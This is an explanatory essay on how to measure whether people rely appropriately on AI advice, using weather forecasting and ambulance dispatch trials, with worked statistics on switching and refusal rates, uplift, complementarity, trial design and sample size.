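Suppose a forecaster first expects a hurricane's maximum wind to be 100 knots, the AI predicts 120, and the forecaster settles on 105. The forecaster moved 5 of the 20 knots toward the AI's prediction, so the weight is 5 / 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the AI had predicted 102 knots, the same move to 105 would have given a weight of 2.5.

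Nobody can calculate this weight for the official hurricane forecasts of 2025, because there is no record of what the forecasters would have predicted before they saw the AI models' output. If their final tracks are close to the AI models' tracks, the forecasters may have followed the AI or reached the same conclusion from other guidance.

A high weight is not necessarily good. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in a series of experiments, including one on forecasting the popularity of songs, that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Whether this greater reliance is welcome depends on how good the algorithm is. In the hurricane example, moving to 105 knots was too cautious if the wind reached 118 and a mistake if it reached 98.

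### Correct switching and correct refusal

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal as following the AI's recommendations if and only if they are correct. An obvious measure is how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice, but this also counts cases where the AI merely confirmed what the person already thought.

Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. They record a first answer and count only the decisions where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. This gives two rates:

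correct switching = correct switches to the AI's answer / cases where only the AI was right at first

correct refusal = correct refusals of the AI's answer / cases where only the person was right at first

The paper calls these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

Suppose that a forecaster makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether storms will produce large hail:

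| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **80** |

The correct switching rate is 14 / 20 = 0.70, and the correct refusal rate is 6 / 10 = 0.60. The forecaster was right 70 times before seeing the advice and 80 times afterwards. The AI alone was also right 80 times. Therefore:

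uplift = 80 − 70 = 10

complementarity = 80 − max(70, 80) = 0

The forecaster gained six correct decisions by rejecting bad advice and lost six by rejecting good advice. Following the AI every time would have produced the same score with less work. To beat the AI, the forecaster would have to gain more decisions than they lost. Rejecting bad advice in eight of the ten cases instead of six, for example, would raise the total to 82.

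The forecaster still had some ability to distinguish good advice from bad. They switched in 18 of the 30 cases where only one of the two was right. If they had switched in a random 60% of those cases, they would on average have gained 12 correct answers and lost six, finishing with 76. They got four more right than that, but still did no better than the AI.

The simpler measure gives a very different impression. The forecaster ended up agreeing with the AI in 74 of the 80 cases where it was right, or 92.5%, and rejected its answer in six of the 20 cases where it was wrong, or 30%. The 92.5% is high mainly because the forecaster needed no help in 60 of those 80 cases, and the 30% is low partly because the forecaster had independently made the same mistake as the AI in ten of the 20.

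Evaluators have to report both rates, because anything that makes people more willing to follow the AI tends to raise switching and lower refusal. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern when an AI explained its advice with examples. People switched correctly more often than those who saw explanations based on the case's features, but they refused correctly less often than those who saw no explanation.

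A single combined score can hide this trade-off because, if an AI is usually right, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

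### Criticism of the two rates

Both rates depend on a small part of the data. In the example, the refusal rate comes from only ten of the 100 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88% even if those ten are independent. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because people get fewer chances to refuse bad advice. Those few decisions may still be the most important ones if they include a tornado the AI missed.

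The rates also count every acceptance of wrong advice as a failure, although people cannot detect some errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is more accurate than the person on average, the person should always follow it, so the correct refusal rate is zero. A low refusal rate is much stronger evidence of carelessness if forecasters could have recognised the mistakes, for example because the AI had a known fault with storms near mountains.

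Another objection is that the rates exclude cases in which wrong AI advice helps. For example, a forecaster may plan to issue no warning while the AI recommends a severe thunderstorm warning. The disagreement prompts the forecaster to look more closely at the radar and correctly issue a tornado warning. Schemmer and colleagues would class this as collaboration and leave it out of both rates.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Ten studies used a simpler check of final decisions against right and wrong advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a newer "dominance" approach, which measures whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. It covers all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers, so the tornado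 warning would count as a benefit. Another proposal accounts for explanations that are wrong even though the advice is right.

More categories don't solve the problem of small samples, because a trial with few AI errors will have even fewer in each category. For a yes-or-no decision, the two rates are probably still the best summary, provided the researchers also publish the full table of counts so others can calculate different measures.

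The review gives a stronger reason to be cautious about applying existing results to weather services. Of its 22 studies, 20 used novice participants and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured how people reacted to an unfamiliar system on a single occasion, whereas a forecaster may work with the same model for years.

### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

Twenty of the 22 studies asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Without that first answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway. But asking for it may change how much people rely on the advice.

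Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice could make them better at using that advice. Someone who must commit to an answer has to examine the case, and may then notice that the AI has overlooked something. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance. Asking for a first answer has much the same effect, so people in a trial that does this may show better judgement than they would at work, where the AI's map is already on the screen.

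Writing down an answer first could also make people more stubborn. A forecaster who has written "no hail" may look for reasons to defend that answer, or be embarrassed to change it. Correct switching would then fall and correct refusal would rise. The extra step also takes time, which is a serious drawback when a forecaster has only minutes to issue a warning.

Researchers can test for these effects by randomly choosing the cases in which the forecaster must give a first answer before seeing the advice. In the other cases, the forecaster sees the advice from the start. If final accuracy is similar in both sets, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, the extra question probably did little to distort the results. If accuracy differs, the question itself affects decisions, and the weather service might want to add it to the routine.

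### Planted errors, override logs and withheld advice

When an AI is rarely wrong, researchers can plant wrong advice to see whether people notice. This provides enough errors to estimate how often people reject bad advice, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. This method is also suitable only for replays, since nobody should give a forecaster false guidance while a real storm is approaching.

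A better option is to select cases where the AI really was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues did this when they had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was 86% accurate, so it would have misjudged about two reviews in a random set of 16. They instead chose sets in which it misjudged eight.

| | Correct switching | Correct refusal | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
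|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with explanation | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations increased correct switching (p = 0.05) without significantly reducing correct refusal. This is more encouraging than the studies where people simply became more compliant. But the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how people would do with the same AI in normal use, where it would be right much more often. Participants who sensed that the advice was no better than chance would have been sensible to ignore it. Weather researchers who fill a replay with an AI's worst days will face the same problem, and could reduce it by including many ordinary days.

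Override logs record whether and how people change the AI's output during their normal work, so they avoid artificial cases. But they don't record a person's own answer before seeing that output. A forecaster who leaves an automated forecast unchanged may have checked it carefully, agreed by coincidence or not looked at it. The logs also depend on the software working properly, as the faulty outline controls in the 2016 hazard information experiment showed.

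Logs are more useful when researchers also score the forecasts with the overrides removed, as they did in 2017. The comparison shows whether the overrides improved the forecasts, but not what the same forecasters would have produced if they had never seen the automated version.

Randomly withheld advice can answer that question. For each case, chance decides whether the forecaster sees the AI's advice, and the researchers record the advice even when it is hidden. With the same forecaster and AI as in the worked example, and enough cases to smooth out luck, the results would be:

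| | Forecaster right, advice hidden | Forecaster right, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 75% | 92.5% |
| AI wrong | 50% | 30% |

Good advice raises accuracy by 17.5 percentage points and bad advice lowers it by 20. No one had to give a first answer for these measurements. If the advice never pushes anyone away from the answer it recommends, we can also calculate the switching and refusal rates from this table. In the top row, good advice could have corrected at most 25% of the cases and it corrected 17.5%, so the switching rate is 17.5 / 25 = 0.70. In the bottom row, accuracy fell from 50% to 30%, so the refusal rate is 30 / 50 = 0.60.

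This method needs a larger trial. With 100 decisions in each condition, the comparison in the bottom row would be between two sets of only 20 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of bad advice would run from roughly a 50-point fall to a 10-point rise. The method also can't show whether a particular decision was a correct switch, because each forecaster sees each case only once.

For a weather service, withholding the tool is probably the best way to measure its overall effect, because it mostly preserves the normal way of working. A smaller set of replays with first answers could then show how individual mistakes happen. Override logs are most useful after adoption, when the service can no longer easily withhold the tool and wants to know whether habits are changing.

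### Measures for probability forecasts

All of these rates assume that an answer is either right or wrong, which doesn't fit a forecast such as a 40% chance of hail. Treating every forecast above a threshold as a "yes" can misrepresent how much the AI's advice changed it. With a threshold of 50%, a forecaster who moves from 45% to 55% after seeing the advice counts as having switched completely, while one who moves from 10% to 45% counts as having ignored it.

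It is better to keep the probabilities and measure how much each revision changes the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster first gives a storm a 20% chance of producing hail, the AI gives it 60%, and the forecaster settles on 40%. The weight of advice is 0.5. The forecaster's score improves from 0.64 to 0.36 if hail falls and worsens from 0.04 to 0.16 if it doesn't.

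One storm therefore can't show whether the forecaster was right to move. If storms like this produce hail with a frequency p, the average improvement is:

improvement = 0.28p − 0.12(1 − p) = 0.40p − 0.12

The revision helps on average if p is above 30%, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts. Only a record of many similar storms can show whether p is above 30%.

With enough storms, researchers can also calculate how much weight the advice deserved. Let f be the forecaster's first probability, a the AI's probability and o the outcome, which is 1 if hail fell and 0 if it did not. The single weight that would have given the best average Brier score is:

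best weight = Σ(a − f)(o − f) / Σ(a − f)²

If the forecaster's initial forecast was 20% and the AI's was 60% for each of ten storms, and five produced hail, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which would have moved the forecaster to the observed rate of 50%. A forecaster who moved only to 30%, a weight of 0.25, relied on the AI too little. If only three storms had produced hail, 0.25 would have been exactly right.

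A forecaster can give the AI's advice the right weight on average and still misjudge when to rely on it. Suppose the best weight for the advice is 0.75 for isolated storms and 0.25 for lines of storms, and both kinds are equally common. A forecaster who always uses 0.5 has the right average but hasn't learned when the AI is reliable. Comparing actual and best weights for each kind of storm would reveal this, as the switching and refusal rates do for yes-or-no decisions. Researchers should define the kinds of storm in advance. Sorting cases by whether the AI or the forecaster scored better would mostly sort them by luck, because a good 20% forecast scores badly whenever the hazard occurs.

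Neighbouring points on an outlook map share the same storms, so they are not independent evidence. In live weather, new radar scans also arrive between a forecaster's first and final maps, and the forecaster may move towards the AI's forecast because the radar supports it. Researchers could freeze the other data while the forecaster considers the advice, which is easy in a replay but unrealistic in a live test. Otherwise, they need a comparison group without the AI, as with the afternoon WoFS updates.

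## Designing a trial: realism, comparison groups and sample size

Measures of uplift and reliance describe only the cases in the trial, which may differ greatly from the cases people meet at work. Ecological validity, or how far a result holds in the real setting, therefore depends partly on the choice of cases. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that researchers who want to generalise to a setting must sample its situations as carefully as they sample people. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe his complaint about a "double standard" in which psychologists scrutinised how they chose participants but generalised freely from situations they had made up in a laboratory.

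In a 1944 experiment on how people judge size, Brunswik sampled situations from everyday life instead of picking ones that were convenient or striking. A researcher followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of the object she was looking at. This gave 180 situations.

Brunswik used "ecological validity" in a narrower sense, for the correlation between a cue and the thing a person is trying to judge. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, object that researchers now use the term to criticise experiments without saying which real setting they have in mind. They recommend naming the setting. Researchers can then design a trial to answer a specific question, such as "Would this hold on a night shift with two nurses taking calls?", rather than "Is this realistic?", which is too vague to test.

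### The mix of cases

An AI that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen shows how much the mix of cases matters. It alerts the dispatcher when it suspects that someone's heart has stopped. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report that it caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls. Only about 0.7% of all calls were cardiac arrests. The table applies these rates to 10,000 ordinary calls and to an invented test set in which half the calls are arrests.

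| 10,000 calls | Arrests | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 66 | 56 | 258 | 82% |
| Half arrests | 5,000 | 4,250 | 130 | 3% |

Dispatchers tested on the second set would quickly learn to obey every alert. If they did the same in a real control room, they would send ambulances to many people whose hearts were beating normally.

The details within each case also need to be combined as they are in real life. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, a paper on testing medical self-triage, gives age as an example. Older people have a higher risk of some diseases, but varying age and symptoms independently removes that link. People who sensibly use age as a clue at work may then do badly in the test.

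A random sample will contain very few of the rare cases that worry a service most. Researchers can include extra hard cases and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in service. Suppose an AI adds 6 correct decisions per 100 in routine cases and loses 4 per 100 in hard ones, and hard cases make up a tenth of the work. The average effect in service is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 more correct decisions per 100. An unweighted test with equal numbers of both kinds would show a gain of only 1 per 100.

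The sample should also include uneventful cases, as the radar researchers recommended after their 2010 experiment, and cases where the AI is wrong. *Collaborative Exploration of Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance for NWS Forecast Operations* (Wilson, Burke and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 16 forecasters used the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) in two replayed events. The researchers chose the events for their mixture of useful and misleading guidance. Both were about two and a half years old and came from outside the local forecasters' region, so that few people would remember them.

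The researchers also gave forecasters the roles they would have in a real event, their usual kinds of data and a briefing like the one at a change of shift. But a pilot had shown that issuing warnings as well was too much work, so they gave that task to a supporting forecaster. This made the exercise manageable but removed the duty most likely to compete with WoFS for a forecaster's attention. Wherever possible, a trial should keep such duties, along with the usual interruptions and deadlines.

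### Does realism cost too much control?

Many researchers would argue that realism makes it harder to tell what caused a result. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off, based on interviews with 16 people who had run studies of AI assistance. Long studies in real workplaces resemble normal use, but they give participants more chances to share what the AI told them and people in the control group more chances to use AI secretly. Short laboratory studies prevent most of this but may not reflect how people use AI at work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which were done in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings.

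Brunswik argued that tidy experiments are less controlled than they seem. *Keep it real*, a paper on brain research, explains his view that researchers who reduce the world to a few hand-picked variables often fail to isolate the one they care about, and also create combinations that do not occur naturally.

Random assignment gives more convincing evidence of whether an AI helps, and it doesn't require identical or simplified cases. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish dispatch centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance, chance decided whether the dispatcher saw which patient the AI rated most at risk. The main measure was whether the ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by a standard score based on pulse, breathing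 and other vital signs. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.047). Patients and working conditions varied as they normally would, but because assignment was random, this did not bias the comparison.

Varied cases make an effect harder to detect, so a realistic trial has to be larger and costs more. It is also hard to define the population of cases to sample from, a problem Brunswik acknowledged but never resolved. A dispatch centre can draw cases from last year's calls, but it needs to know how the team will perform on next year's, when there may be a new virus or fewer ambulances.

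He did accept "hybrid" designs as a compromise. These start with representative cases and add some experimental control, though he regretted that they would probably be more popular than the full method. A replay of randomly chosen shifts, with access to the AI assigned at random, is a hybrid and is often the best design a service has the resources to run.

### Five designs and their biases

| Design | What researchers compare | Main bias | Example |
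|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same people's work before and after they get the tool | Practice, newer data and other changes count as effects of the tool | Morning outlooks and afternoon WoFS updates |
| Separate groups | People with the tool and other people without it, on the same cases | One group may be more skilled by chance | Radar replays, 2013 |
| Rotation | Each person's work with the tool on some cases and without it on others | Lessons learned from the tool carry over to work without it | Radar replays, 2015 |
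| Historical baseline | Work with the tool and past records | The old cases and working conditions were different | Radar replays, 2012 |
| Live service | Real cases that chance assigns to be handled with or without the tool | Staff may get round the assignment | Swedish ambulance trial |

Rotation is usually best for replays because it removes most of the effect of individual skill. Separate groups are better if the tool teaches people something they cannot then forget.

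Live trials are the most realistic but give researchers the least control over what staff do. Spangler and colleagues expected some dispatchers to repeat a comparison if randomisation had withheld the AI's choice. Their software gave a repeated comparison the same assignment, but dispatchers could get a new random assignment by adding another patient. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because dispatchers compared the same patients again before any ambulance had left, and 200 of these had first been assigned to the control group. They think this probably didn't bias the result, because patients in the two groups were similar. Assigning whole shifts instead of single decisions would make it harder for dispatchers to get around their assignment, but would leave fewer independent units to compare.

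A service that cannot give every team a new tool at once can randomize the order in which teams receive it. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that companies rarely do this, even though many already release products in stages.

Control groups now need more protection from exposure to AI than they did in the radar experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get AI help without looking for it. Researchers can restrict the computers, keep the groups apart and offer an amnesty afterwards to people who admit breaking the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features disabled for the control group. The 2021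 outlook experiment lacked this precaution.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

A service can learn whether to provide the AI by comparing people working alone with people who have the AI. Comparing people who have the AI with the AI alone shows whether letting people overrule it improves decisions. If researchers compare only people alone and the AI alone, they learn which is more accurate but not how the two would perform together.

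The Swedish trial allows all three comparisons, because the software stored the AI's choice every time. If dispatchers had followed the AI in every situation where they saw its choice, they would have been right 72.2% of the time. So, in percentage points:

uplift = 68.3 − 62.5 = 5.8

complementarity = 68.3 − 72.2 = −3.9

The AI helped, but on average the dispatchers lost accuracy by overruling it. The 72.2% comes from an analysis that the researchers added after the trial. It does not show how a service without people would perform, because dispatchers had already removed situations that should be decided on other grounds, such as a patient lying outside in the cold.

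The Copenhagen trial shows that an AI may not help dispatchers even if it is more accurate than they are. Across all calls, the AI detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But when the researchers randomised whether dispatchers saw the AI's alerts, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. These last two rates are high because the researchers counted only arrests that the AI had flagged, which were probably the more obvious ones.

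That choice limited the trial in two ways. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts did so well that even obeying every alert could have added only 9.5 points. The trial also could not reveal any harm in the 15% of arrests that the AI missed. A dispatcher who is used to alerts might be reassured when none appears. Researchers could test for this by assigning dispatchers to work with or without the system for weeks at a time and counting every arrest.

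### Why cases matter as much as people

A trial's result depends partly on which cases happened to be in it. Suppose that it has K cases, and that n people with the tool and n people without it work on each. Let t be the standard deviation of the tool's true effect from one case to another, and s the standard deviation of individual results within a group on the same case. Then:

variance of the average effect = t²/K + 2s²/(Kn)

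The t²/K term comes from the choice of cases. The 2s²/(Kn) term comes from differences between people's results on the same case, and has a factor of 2 because both groups contribute. Differences in how hard the cases are do not matter, because both groups face the same cases.

An example trial has nine cases and ten people per group, as in the 2015 radar experiment for any two of its update speeds. The example assumes that the tool's effect on lead time varies between cases with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and that individual results vary by 8 minutes. Both of the figures in minutes are invented.

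variance = 4²/9 + 2 × 8²/(9 × 10) = 1.78 + 1.42 = 3.20

The standard error is the square root of this, or 1.79 minutes. A trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Cases | People per group on each case | Standard error | Effect it can probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1.79 min | 5.0 min |
| 9 | 20 | 1.58 min | 4.4 min |
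| 9 | Unlimited | 1.33 min | 3.7 min |
| 18 | 10 | 1.26 min | 3.5 min |

Doubling the number of cases therefore helps more than adding any number of forecasters. The advantage would be smaller if the tool helped about equally in every case, because t would then be close to zero.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and randomly sampled from those the service will meet. If researchers pick nine dramatic storms, or nine storms from the same week, the true uncertainty is larger. The formula also assumes that individual results are independent, which isn't true if the same people work on all the cases. Suppose that ten people with the tool and ten without it work on all nine cases, and that people's general tendency to warn early or late has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. This adds 2 × 3²/10 = 1.8 to the variance and raises the standard error to 2.24 minutes. Rotation cancels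 most of this extra variance, but not the part that arises because the tool helps some people more than others.

Psychologists have the same problem in experiments that use words and pictures. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that an analysis must treat the items as a sample if its conclusion is to cover other items. *Power contours* (2019) notes that the number and variety of items limit an experiment's power even with infinitely many participants. In simulations of an online experiment on word production, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) found that 45 participants were enough with 90 items, but 96 participants were too few with 20 items.

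Some researchers think statistical power is the wrong goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer, so studies should richly describe how AI changes people's behaviour. That may be right for biological risk, but a dispatch centre must decide whether to adopt the tool. *Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would require about 70% more cases for the same power. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim about AI in general, but it is less important when the next step is only a parallel run, in which no patient's care depends on the tool.

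### An invented trial for ambulance dispatchers

The ambulance service of a large city might want to test an assistant like the Swedish one. When an ambulance becomes free and several patients are waiting, the assistant marks the patient it rates as most at risk. The service would start with replays, because mistakes in a replay cannot hurt anyone.

The researchers take a year of records, all later than the assistant's training data, and divide them into two-hour blocks. They randomly draw 80 blocks with an ambulance shortage and 16 without one. Nights and quiet afternoons therefore appear in each sample about as often as they do among all blocks of that kind. Dispatchers use their normal software, answer calls from ambulance crews as usual, and don't know in advance whether a block includes a shortage.

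Dispatch is harder to replay than weather because sending an ambulance to one patient makes it unavailable for another, while a forecaster's decisions don't change a storm's path. After each decision, the replay therefore returns to what really happened, so that everyone faces the same next choice. Dispatchers will notice that this is slightly unrealistic, but without the reset, researchers would soon be comparing decisions about different patients.

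Thirty-two dispatchers each work 24 blocks over six shifts. Eight people work on every block, and four of them, chosen at random, have the assistant. The randomization is constrained so that each dispatcher has it for half of their blocks. The others see the same screen with the assistant switched off. The software records the assistant's choice every time, and these records are used to score the AI alone. To look for carry-over, the researchers check whether dispatchers get better at working without the assistant after they have used it. Spangler and colleagues found no such improvement in their control group over nearly four years.

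The main measure is the percentage of decisions that send the ambulance to the sickest patient, using the vital signs that crews later recorded. These are imperfect, because a patient's condition may have changed during the wait. If the effect varies between blocks by 12 percentage points and individual results by 20, the standard error is:

√(12²/80 + 2 × 20²/(80 × 4)) = 2.07 percentage points

The trial can then probably detect an uplift of 5.8 points, the same as in Sweden. A pilot should check the assumed values of 12 and 20 before anyone books 1,536 hours of dispatchers' time.

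The researchers also measure workload, decision time, how often seriously ill patients had to wait, and whether dispatchers followed the assistant when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. In Sweden, the median time from comparison to dispatch was 96 seconds with the AI and 202 seconds without it. The shorter time could mean that dispatchers agreed sooner or that they thought less.

The stopping rule is to finish all 96 blocks and analyse the main measure once. Researchers who test for a benefit at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05 have about a 14% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. An independent monitor may pause the trial if advice is late or missing in more than 5% of decisions, or if control dispatchers get access to the assistant. Nobody may stop it because the results look good or a deadline is near. Spangler and colleagues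 ended their trial at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. Their result was so close to the significance threshold that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could make it non-significant.

The service sets the conditions for a parallel run before the first replay:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Uplift in correct decisions | The whole 95% confidence interval is above zero |
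| Time to decide | On average, no more than 10 seconds longer with the assistant |
| Seriously ill patients left waiting | Doctors review every case and find no repeated fault in the assistant |
| Advice late or missing | Less than 1% of decisions |

The condition on seriously ill patients depends on doctors' judgement because the replays will include too few of these patients for a useful statistical test. There is no condition on complementarity, so the service can still go ahead if dispatchers do worse than the assistant alone, as they did in Sweden, but it should find out which kinds of advice they wrongly reject. Telling dispatchers when the assistant is confident may not be enough. The Swedish system did this, and dispatchers followed its advice about equally often whether its confidence was high (81.7%) or low (80.3%).

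During the parallel run, the assistant assesses real patients for six months, including a winter, but dispatchers do not see its choices. This tests what the replays could not, such as whether the system keeps running. In Copenhagen, the AI processed only 74.7% of calls because of downtime. The service also checks whether accuracy falls as patients and record-keeping change. If possible, it uses the same version of the assistant throughout.

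If the parallel run goes well, the service can show the advice to dispatchers in a randomised live trial, with an independent committee to watch for harm. That trial would have to be large. Spangler and colleagues aimed for 1,500 situations in total to detect a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, but this was probably too few, because the standard formula gives about 1,370 per group, or 2,740 in total. At the rate the Swedish centres collected usable situations, reaching 2,740 would take more than eight years, so the city would need either far more shortages than those centres had or several other services to join the trial.
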